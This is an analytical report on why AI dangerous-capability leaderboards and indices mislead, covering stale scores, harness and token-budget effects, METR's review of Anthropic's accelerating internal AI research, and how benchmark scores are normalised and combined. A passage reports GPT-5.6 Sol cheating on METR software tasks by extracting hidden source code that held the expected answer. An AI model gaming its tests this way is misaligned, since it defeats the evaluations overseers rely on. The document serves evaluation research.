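Copying also adds delays and omissions. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's counters showed 13 months for RepliBench, ChemBench and MakeMeSay, which is roughly the time since developers released the record-holding models. The counters therefore probably show the age of the record rather than the time since anyone last ran the test.

A record may be old because nobody has tested a newer model, as Otto said of RepliBench in January, because newer models did worse, or because the leaderboard's owners missed a result. The first explanation is wrong for MakeMeSay, because xAI had used the game to test Grok 4 and published a document on that model in August 2025. Either Grok 4 didn't beat the 60% record or TakeOverBench's owners hadn't added its score, and the counter would show 13 months in both cases.

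The time-horizon entry was much newer, at four months old, but it was also out of date. It still showed 12% for Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to the 4 hours and 49 minutes reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By March, METR had published a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or 30% on TakeOverBench's scale. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, so TakeOverBench had apparently missed two records in a row.

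A reader could not have corrected the entry by extrapolating from the earlier trend. METR's original research found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate the step from 4 hours 49 minutes to 12 hours should have taken about nine months. Anthropic released the 12-hour model in February, less than three months after Opus 4.5. An entry's age is therefore a poor guide to how wrong it is, because a 13-month-old score may still be the record while a four-month-old score in a fast-moving field can be badly out of date.

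Copying can also remove the uncertainty around a result. METR's estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon had an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, the time horizon fell to 27 minutes. TakeOverBench's list of benchmarks gives only one figure, 12%.

A "best known score" is best read as a lower bound on what AI systems can do in the test. If one model really scored 68%, the best model can do at least that well. The true maximum may be higher because nobody tested the strongest model, because its developer kept the score private, because testers didn't get its best performance, or because the leaderboard's owner missed the result. Outsiders can't measure these gaps, so they don't know how far the true maximum is above the displayed score. Even the lower bound is only approximate, because the highest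 of many noisy results is probably partly due to luck, especially when testers ran few games or tasks. Epoch AI's check offers some reassurance that plain exaggeration doesn't add much to this error, at least on a public science test.

Policymakers can therefore safely say "the best known score is 68%" but not "AI systems are at 68%". An old score also isn't evidence that progress has stopped, because the line on a chart goes flat whenever people stop testing.

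More complete dates would make leaderboards easier to interpret. GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight* (2026), another public collection of AI data, gives every chart its own "data as of" date and automatically updates its two fastest-changing series, including METR's time horizon, each month. A leaderboard could also show when the developer released the model, when someone ran the test and when the owner last looked for newer results. With all three dates, readers could tell whether an old record still stands or the entry is out of date.

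### An outside check at Anthropic

Even a carefully updated leaderboard will not include models that only their developer can use. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much such models can matter. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and that Anthropic left much of this evidence unpublished. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought its results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

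In informal polls at Anthropic in autumn 2026, staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were working at about 12 times their normal productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and it had good reason to distrust impressions of productivity. In an experiment that METR (2025) describes in a progress report, software developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools made them faster.

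The more useful measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

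METR broadly confirmed the company's calculation, since the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. The missing models had more effect on the shape of the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks this interpretation doesn't hold once the internal models are included. A leaderboard of public models can therefore be accurate and still miss an acceleration inside a company.

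METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the closest thing to a documented case of a company's disclosure understating a dangerous capability, but it doesn't show that Anthropic published a false number. In August the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By a simple calculation, if progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is also less than double.

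The assessment was only partly independent. METR had about 11 weeks, some 15 interviews and extensive internal data, but Anthropic supplied the data and withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate the real improvement. It judged that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval.

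Readers of the public version can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, where it previously relied on Anthropic's.

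METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and marks only three as done without company involvement. All three cover models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could test without asking the developer. Outsiders still need permission from a company like Anthropic to examine its unreleased models.

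## Why scores from different test set-ups are hard to compare

Even if companies published all their results, a leaderboard could mislead readers by listing scores from different test set-ups in the same column. A benchmark sets the tasks, but the tester chooses nearly everything else, and most of those choices can change the score.

### What moves a score

Epoch AI has examined how tests are run, from the wording of the prompt to the company hosting the model, and has measured how several of these factors affect scores.

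Testers rarely use the same prompt. The wording of the instructions differs across four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference was not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. For a modern reasoning model on a simple question set, the prompt usually has little effect on the score.

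The agent software, or harness, matters far more on agent tasks because it determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can see. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch AI found the effect especially large for weaker models.

Agents also need a simulated computer to work on, and it may be faulty. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests in which government testers from the UK, Australia and the European Union ran two open models on Cybench and a similar hacking benchmark. The models ran into bugs in the simulated machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable model would probably have found, so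 the same bugs would lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

A faulty test environment can raise scores too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the example of IQuest-Coder, which beat much larger models on SWE-bench. Apparently because of a setup error, the test environment contained the later history of each software project, and the model read the solutions there.

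Scores also depend on the grader. A program can check whether a hacking agent found the flag, but many tests use a second AI model to judge the answers. In a separate part of the government exercise, two AI graders assessed how safely agents behaved in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages.

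Epoch AI found that, for open-weight models, the choice of hosting company affected scores the most. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and one did not receive the instruction on how long the model should reason. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, so a careful tester would get a smaller spread. But hosts had more trouble with new models than with established ones, so a leaderboard that adds a model soon after release is the most likely to record hosting errors as a lack of ability.

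Scores on question sets like the Virology Capabilities Test are probably easier to compare across testers than scores on agent tests like Cybench or RepliBench, as long as the testers handle refusals the same way and check for failed requests.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one day

The clearest measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to weapons or hacking. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day.

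The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can take forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record of a long game instead of letting it overflow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

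| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but hardly changed them with the other, so the gap was 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. A reader therefore can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

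OpenAI had already offered an explanation in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize has since found a similar effect in its own runs with Astra.

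Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, unlike Astra's 99.9%, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement, but of 55 points instead of 92. The owner of a leaderboard could make this mistake in good faith by listing the best known score for each model.

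### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success, for example when a model cheats. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

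METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

On TakeOverBench's scale, where 40 hours is 100%, the lowest estimate would be 28% and the other two would be above 100%. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research work.

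Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when testing whether the model can do the job honestly. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, so the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low. Discarding the attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do, though finding a way around a test environment is also a skill, and a worrying one in a hacker.

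METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different results even if they graded cheating the same way.

### Larger budgets, better hackers

Most agent tests set a *token budget*, a limit on how much text the model can process before the run ends. The limit keeps costs down, and until recently it had little effect on scores. In the government exercise, doubling the budget on Cybench and its companion benchmark from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. One of the two models tended to stop early, and the other continued without making much more progress.

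Newer models use the extra tokens better. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary criminal could afford it.

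A low token limit reduces scores most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A test with a smaller budget would have recorded failures for models that could complete the attack with more tokens.

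Estimates of the time horizon change considerably with the token budget. For the best models, UK AISI's estimate of the length of hacking tasks they complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the fact that the estimate rose, because an earlier UK AISI post put the longest task in this set at 12 hours and said that only six tasks took eight hours or more.

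The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, if the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper.

TakeOverBench's supporters can point out that hacking ability rises at either budget, so their main message still holds. Its projections are less reliable because they depend on the budgets used to produce the scores it copied. One recent model's time horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when UK AISI raised the model's budget, so a page that copied the two results at different times would show a sixfold improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

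Larger token budgets don't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Budgets may therefore matter less for virology questions, where the model gets no such feedback, than for hacking.

### Four Cybench scores for late 2025

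Cybench scores show how these effects combine on a dangerous-capability leaderboard. Concordia AI's top score for the third quarter of 2025 was 40.0. TakeOverBench lists 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a figure it took from the official Cybench website. Anthropic released that model on 29 September, one day before the quarter ended.

Anthropic's own figures for the same model are much higher. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports a score of 76.5% with ten attempts at each task. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical document published with the model, reports more than 80% with 30 attempts.

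| Who reports the score | Model | Tasks | Attempts at each task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | The best of those it tested | Probably 40 | Not stated in its summary | 40.0% |
| TakeOverBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably 40 | Probably 1 | 55% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 10 | 76.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 30 | Over 80% |

Anthropic left out three tasks because of technical difficulties, but this explains only a little of the gap between 55% and 76.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the full set would have been about 71% if it had failed all three and about 78% if it had solved them all.

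The number of attempts probably explains most of the remaining difference. All 16 scores in TakeOverBench's Cybench table match, after rounding, a whole number of tasks out of 40, as they would with one attempt per task. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Its harness may also have been better, so the two effects are hard to separate exactly.

No formula can convert one kind of score into the other. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 55% chance on every task, it would solve almost all of them within ten attempts. It solved 76.5%, which suggests that it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20% on TakeOverBench and 35.9% in Anthropic's ten-attempt test, a much larger proportional difference than Sonnet 4.5's.

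The two methods differ less on the improvement between models than on each model's score. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose by 35 points on TakeOverBench and by about 41 in Anthropic's tests. Comparing the older model's TakeOverBench score with the newer model's score from Anthropic would give a rise of more than 56 points.

Concordia AI's top score on Cybench is 40.0 and TakeOverBench's is 55%, a difference of six tasks on a 40-task test. The gap has at least two plausible explanations. TakeOverBench's top score belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Concordia AI included in its biology tests. If Concordia AI also ran that model on Cybench, a weaker harness or a tighter limit probably lowered its score, perhaps along with some bad luck. If it didn't, the 40.0 came from another model, and the gap mostly reflects which models each page covers. TakeOverBench's next-best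 score is 38%, only one task below Concordia AI's. The summary of Concordia AI's findings doesn't name the model that scored 40.0, so readers need the full report to decide between the two explanations.

Changing the set-up can also change which model comes first. Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard* lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 20%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5%. On TakeOverBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 20% and o1-preview has 10%. Some of the difference may be chance, since each task is worth 2.5 points and Princeton ran o1-preview only once. But o1-preview's two scores differ by four tasks, which is a good reason not to treat either page's ranking as settled.

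By November 2025, the best score on Cybench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, had reached 82%, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Anthropic later cut the version it runs to 35 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 100% on them with a single attempt. The number of attempts no longer affects such a model's score, but the benchmark is saturated, so it can't measure further improvement.

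### Ranking models and judging attackers

These Cybench scores may all be correct. Giving two models one attempt at each task in the same harness is a fair way to compare them. Results from ten or thirty attempts are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To track hacking ability over time, UK AISI deliberately tests models with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this set-up understates what models can do. However, the set-up lets UK AISI compare models from different periods. Without the limit, the best models solved so many of the tasks that UK AISI could not calculate a time horizon. For its simulated network attacks, where it wants to see how far a model can get, UK AISI uses up to 100 million tokens.

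Anthropic uses CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses in real software, to argue for testing models with larger budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per task. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it scored 66.7%, which cost about $45 per task. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely stop at $2, so the 66.7% is the better guide to the skill being tested for a government preparing its defences.

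A standard harness has its own bias. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage even if it treats every company's models the same way. It recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use. This is a fair objection to calling a minimal harness neutral, but if every company chose its own settings, the comparison would measure the companies' software as well as their models. That may suit readers who want to compare finished products, but finding out which model is stronger still requires common conditions.

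Testing with the strongest set-up is less well defined, because nobody can be sure of having found it. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. A model's highest known score can therefore rise long after its release, even if the model hasn't changed. But Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. The score would then be higher than what an attacker could achieve on a new target.

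Even the strongest set-up can have a spending limit. Irregular suggests measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $10 each produce two successful break-ins, each success costs $50. On difficult tasks, UK AISI and Irregular found that raising the budget first lowered this figure, because more runs succeeded, and then increased it, because the extra tokens went to runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for an attacker who has to watch costs, though a state might be willing to spend more.

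### Reporting both scores

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both of its harnesses and labels each one. Leaderboards of dangerous capabilities could do the same, with one column for results from a common set-up and another for the best result anyone has obtained. Readers could then rank models by their common set-up results and use the best results to judge possible attacks. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A leaderboard that showed only the 5% figure would greatly understate how useful the model is to a hacker.

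There are good objections to the proposal. Testing twice costs more, especially for the high-budget runs. Companies can also tune a harness for their own model better than outsiders can, so the second column would partly reflect how much effort each company put into tuning. Publishing both numbers also doesn't stop people from mixing them up. ARC Prize labelled its results clearly, but much of the press still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

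Leaderboards can manage the problem of mixing scores from different set-ups by drawing trend lines only through scores from the common set-up. They could show the best results as separate points, each labelled with its harness, number of attempts and budget. Readers would then see the highest known score without mistaking a better harness for a better model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of how the score changes with computing budget. It advises testers to compare generations of models at the same budgets over a wide range, especially where the results may influence policy. Unlike two separate scores, a curve can show whether the score was still rising when the test ended. If it was, the last score is only a lower bound, whereas if it had flattened, a larger budget probably wouldn't help much in that harness. UK AISI already tests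 at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

For biology question sets, where the harness and budget probably matter less, one carefully controlled score will often be enough. Reporting both scores, or a full curve, is most useful for hacking and self-replication, because an agent can keep trying and check whether it has succeeded. TakeOverBench doesn't run tests, so it can't fill a second column by itself, but readers could have seen why Anthropic's 76.5% was not a new record even from a note beside the 55% reading "one attempt, 40 tasks".

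## Turning many scores into one index

A note about attempts and tasks helps a reader compare two Cybench scores, but not a Cybench score with a time horizon in hours. To show both on one chart, a leaderboard's owner has to convert them to a common scale, a step called *normalisation*. The owner also has to choose a rule for combining the converted scores into a single *index*. The conversion method and the rule can each change what readers conclude, even if every original result is correct.

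### What 100% means

TakeOverBench's time-horizon entry shows how much the choice of scale matters. On 29 January 2026, a week after the launch, the owners raised the 100% mark from 8 hours to 40. By simple division, that cut Claude Opus 4.5's result from 60% to 12%. Someone who visited the site before and after the change could have thought AI had become much worse at planning, although nobody had repeated the test.

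METR's Thomas Kwa prompted the change from 8 to 40 hours with a comment under Otto's launch post. He didn't know the exact reasoning behind METR's 40-hour figure, but pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with plans that take only about a week of work. This is a weak argument, but the original 8-hour figure had none. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the change also delays the date the chart reaches 100% by about 16 months, because going from 8 to 40 hours takes 2.3 doublings.

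The conversion also counts every hour equally, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to treating hours as amounts of capability. He gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which are 12% and 30% on TakeOverBench's scale. If hours measured capability, the step between these two neighbouring versions would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts the same, and the two models would be at 73% and 85% if the scale ran from 1 minute to 40 hours. Hours are better for measuring how long a job a model can take over, and doublings are probably better for following the pace of progress, but neither measures danger.

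The other benchmarks have their own meanings of 100%:

| Benchmark | What 100% means on TakeOverBench |
|---|---|
| ChemBench, Virology Capabilities Test, Situational Awareness Dataset | Every question right |
| Cybench | The flag found in every task |
| MLE-bench | A medal in every competition |
| RepliBench | Full marks on its tasks |
| MakeMeSay | A win in every game |
| METR's time horizon | Success half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours |
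| ForecastBench | A result as good as the best forecaster's in the data |

Only the time horizon can go above 100%. On ForecastBench, a new and better forecaster would lower everyone else's percentage even if their forecasts had not become worse.

One reader asked Otto whether a benchmark due to reach 100% within a year meant a takeover within a year. Otto said it didn't, because nobody knows where the red lines are, though he considers human expert level a relevant boundary. The site marks expert level on the charts of individual benchmarks where that makes sense, but not on the home page, where he thought it would be too messy. Without that marker, 48% for virology looks less advanced than 68% for self-proliferation, even though the virology record is more than double the experts' average and the model with the self-proliferation record could not keep copies of itself running.

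Some distortions are easy to remove. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes how the organisation adjusts scores for guessing and for faulty questions before combining them:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (highest possible score − guessing score)

On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 20% after correcting for guessing. The original version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score there was 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50% when rescaled. TakeOverBench's 85% for situational awareness would fall to about 75% if the scale started at 40%, which is close to the score of the weakest model on its list. These corrections make each scale more accurate, but they don't make 50% on one test equivalent to 50% on another.

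### What an average hides

The simplest index is an average. Take an invented index of six tests, each scored from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Model A scores 90 on biology and 10 on each of the other five tests. Model B scores 30 on all six. A's average is (90 + 5 × 10) ÷ 6, or 23.3, so A ranks as safer than B even though it did terribly on the gravest test. Other rules for combining the same scores give a different winner:

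| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23.3 | 30 | A |
| Average with half of all the weight on biology | 50 | 30 | B |
| Square the scores, average them, take the square root | 37.9 | 30 | B |
| Worst single score | 90 | 30 | B |

The ranking flips as soon as biology has more than a quarter of the weight, so equal weights are not a neutral choice.

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index is a plain average of six tests. Claude Opus 4.5's index is 33.6, so its six scores add up to about 202. In principle, two of them could be 100 and the other four close to zero. That is very unlikely, but readers need the separate scores to rule it out. Plain averages have the advantage that one noisy or badly designed test can't determine the ranking, as it easily could if models were ranked by their worst score alone.

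The right way to combine scores depends on how the harm would happen. The highest score matters most if any one capability would be enough to cause a disaster, and the lowest matters most if a disaster would require all of them. TakeOverBench's self-improvement scenario relies only on AI development (61%), so averaging in eight other scores would obscure the relevant one. The collusion scenario relies on long-horizon planning (12%), situational awareness (85%) and political strategy (23%). These average 40%, but if the scenario needs all three, the limiting score is the 12% for planning.

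Even this depends on the choice of units. On the 8-hour scale used at launch, planning would be at 60% and political strategy would become the bottleneck. A minister who asked at launch which capability to watch would have received a different answer a week later. TakeOverBench's owners don't publish a combined figure for any scenario, which is wise because the percentages have so little in common.

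### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. SecureBio uses the same method for its Bio Capabilities Index. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI because most benchmarks saturate quickly and many pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

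The method gives each AI model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic function, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score flattens out near 100% far above that level and near 0% far below it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises between those extremes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

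An invented example shows how the fit connects models that have no test in common. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the older test's difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | Not tested | 73% |

X scored 50% on the older test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0. Under the formula, Y's 88% on the older test puts its capability 2 units above that difficulty, at 2. Y's 27% on the newer test puts its capability 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the newer test's difficulty is 3. Z's 73% on the newer test puts its capability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. Z is 4 units ahead of X, and the formula predicts that X would score about 5% on the newer test.

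This comparison depends on Y, the only model that took both tests. If a better harness had raised Y's score on the newer test from 27% to 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would drop to 2 and Z's estimated capability would drop to 3. Z would lose a quarter of its lead without having changed. In a real index, many models connect the benchmarks, so a single error matters less, but errors that affect most scores on one benchmark still affect the estimates for other models.

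Real scores are also inconsistent with each other, so no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI's current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one, and Epoch AI publishes the average of those values with a 90% interval.

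The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because the percentage depends on the scale. On the one that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 had 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less than 2, so GPT-5's score was more than a third higher.

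The index can't correct flaws in the scores that go into it. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across different settings, and it lists Cybench among the benchmarks for which it relies on scores reported by developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two Cybench scores, 55% with what was probably one attempt and 76.5% with ten, show how much this could matter. If Cybench were the only benchmark, the difference would change the model's index score by about 5 points if Cybench had ARC-AGI's slope, and about 12 if it had WeirdML's. The model's other scores would dilute the effect, but the entire gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is only 20 points. SecureBio runs its tests with identical configurations, so this should affect its index much less.

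### Less precision near the top and bottom

A benchmark works best for models in the middle of its range. Near 100%, even a large gain in capability adds very little to the score, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated capability. For small errors,

error in capability ≈ error in score ÷ (α × p × (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. With ARC-AGI's slope, an error of 3 percentage points changes the estimate by about 0.6 points for a model that scores 50%, but by 3 points for a model that scores 95%. In practice the loss is smaller, because scores near the ceiling also vary less. Under the noise that Epoch AI assumes, a score of 95% gives an estimate about 2.3 times less precise than a score of 50%, and at 99% the factor is about 5.

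Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A biology index also needs scores in this middle range. If leading models got nearly perfect scores on most of SecureBio's tests, the differences between their index scores would mean little until SecureBio added harder tests.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, we can't tell from the data whether the test is hard or impossible. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. On a test of dangerous skills, that error would be falsely reassuring, because models would seem further from having those skills than they are.

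### Are all the points the same size?

Many people want to use an index to find out whether progress is speeding up. This only works if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and Lewis argues that it doesn't. The size of the gaps between models depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shape, and other shapes can fit the scores just as well. He considers this a fairly minor problem, because using another shape would leave the broad picture much the same.

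Lewis's bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If new benchmarks suit new models especially well, part of the apparent progress comes from the choice of tests. Both the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon seem to accelerate in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length and researchers released many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He calls his explanation "far from conclusive", and it would be odd if reasoning models had brought no real acceleration.

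In favour of the index, Ho and colleagues found that it predicts METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. Lewis replies that METR's set of tasks also combines short, easy tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply, so the two measures may share a fault. His objection hardly affects rankings, but it is more serious for estimates of how fast models are improving. For example, METR used a version of this index to find that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast.

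### Projecting the scores forward

TakeOverBench's projections for tests with a maximum score use the same S-shape, but with time in place of capability:

score at time t = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date at which the record passes 50%, and k is the pace of progress. Suppose the record was 20% a year ago and is 50% today. The curve through those two points reaches 80% in one year and 94% in two. Now suppose the older score came from a weak harness, and a better one would have produced 30%. The corrected curve reaches only 70% in one year, and it passes 90% after 31 months instead of 19.

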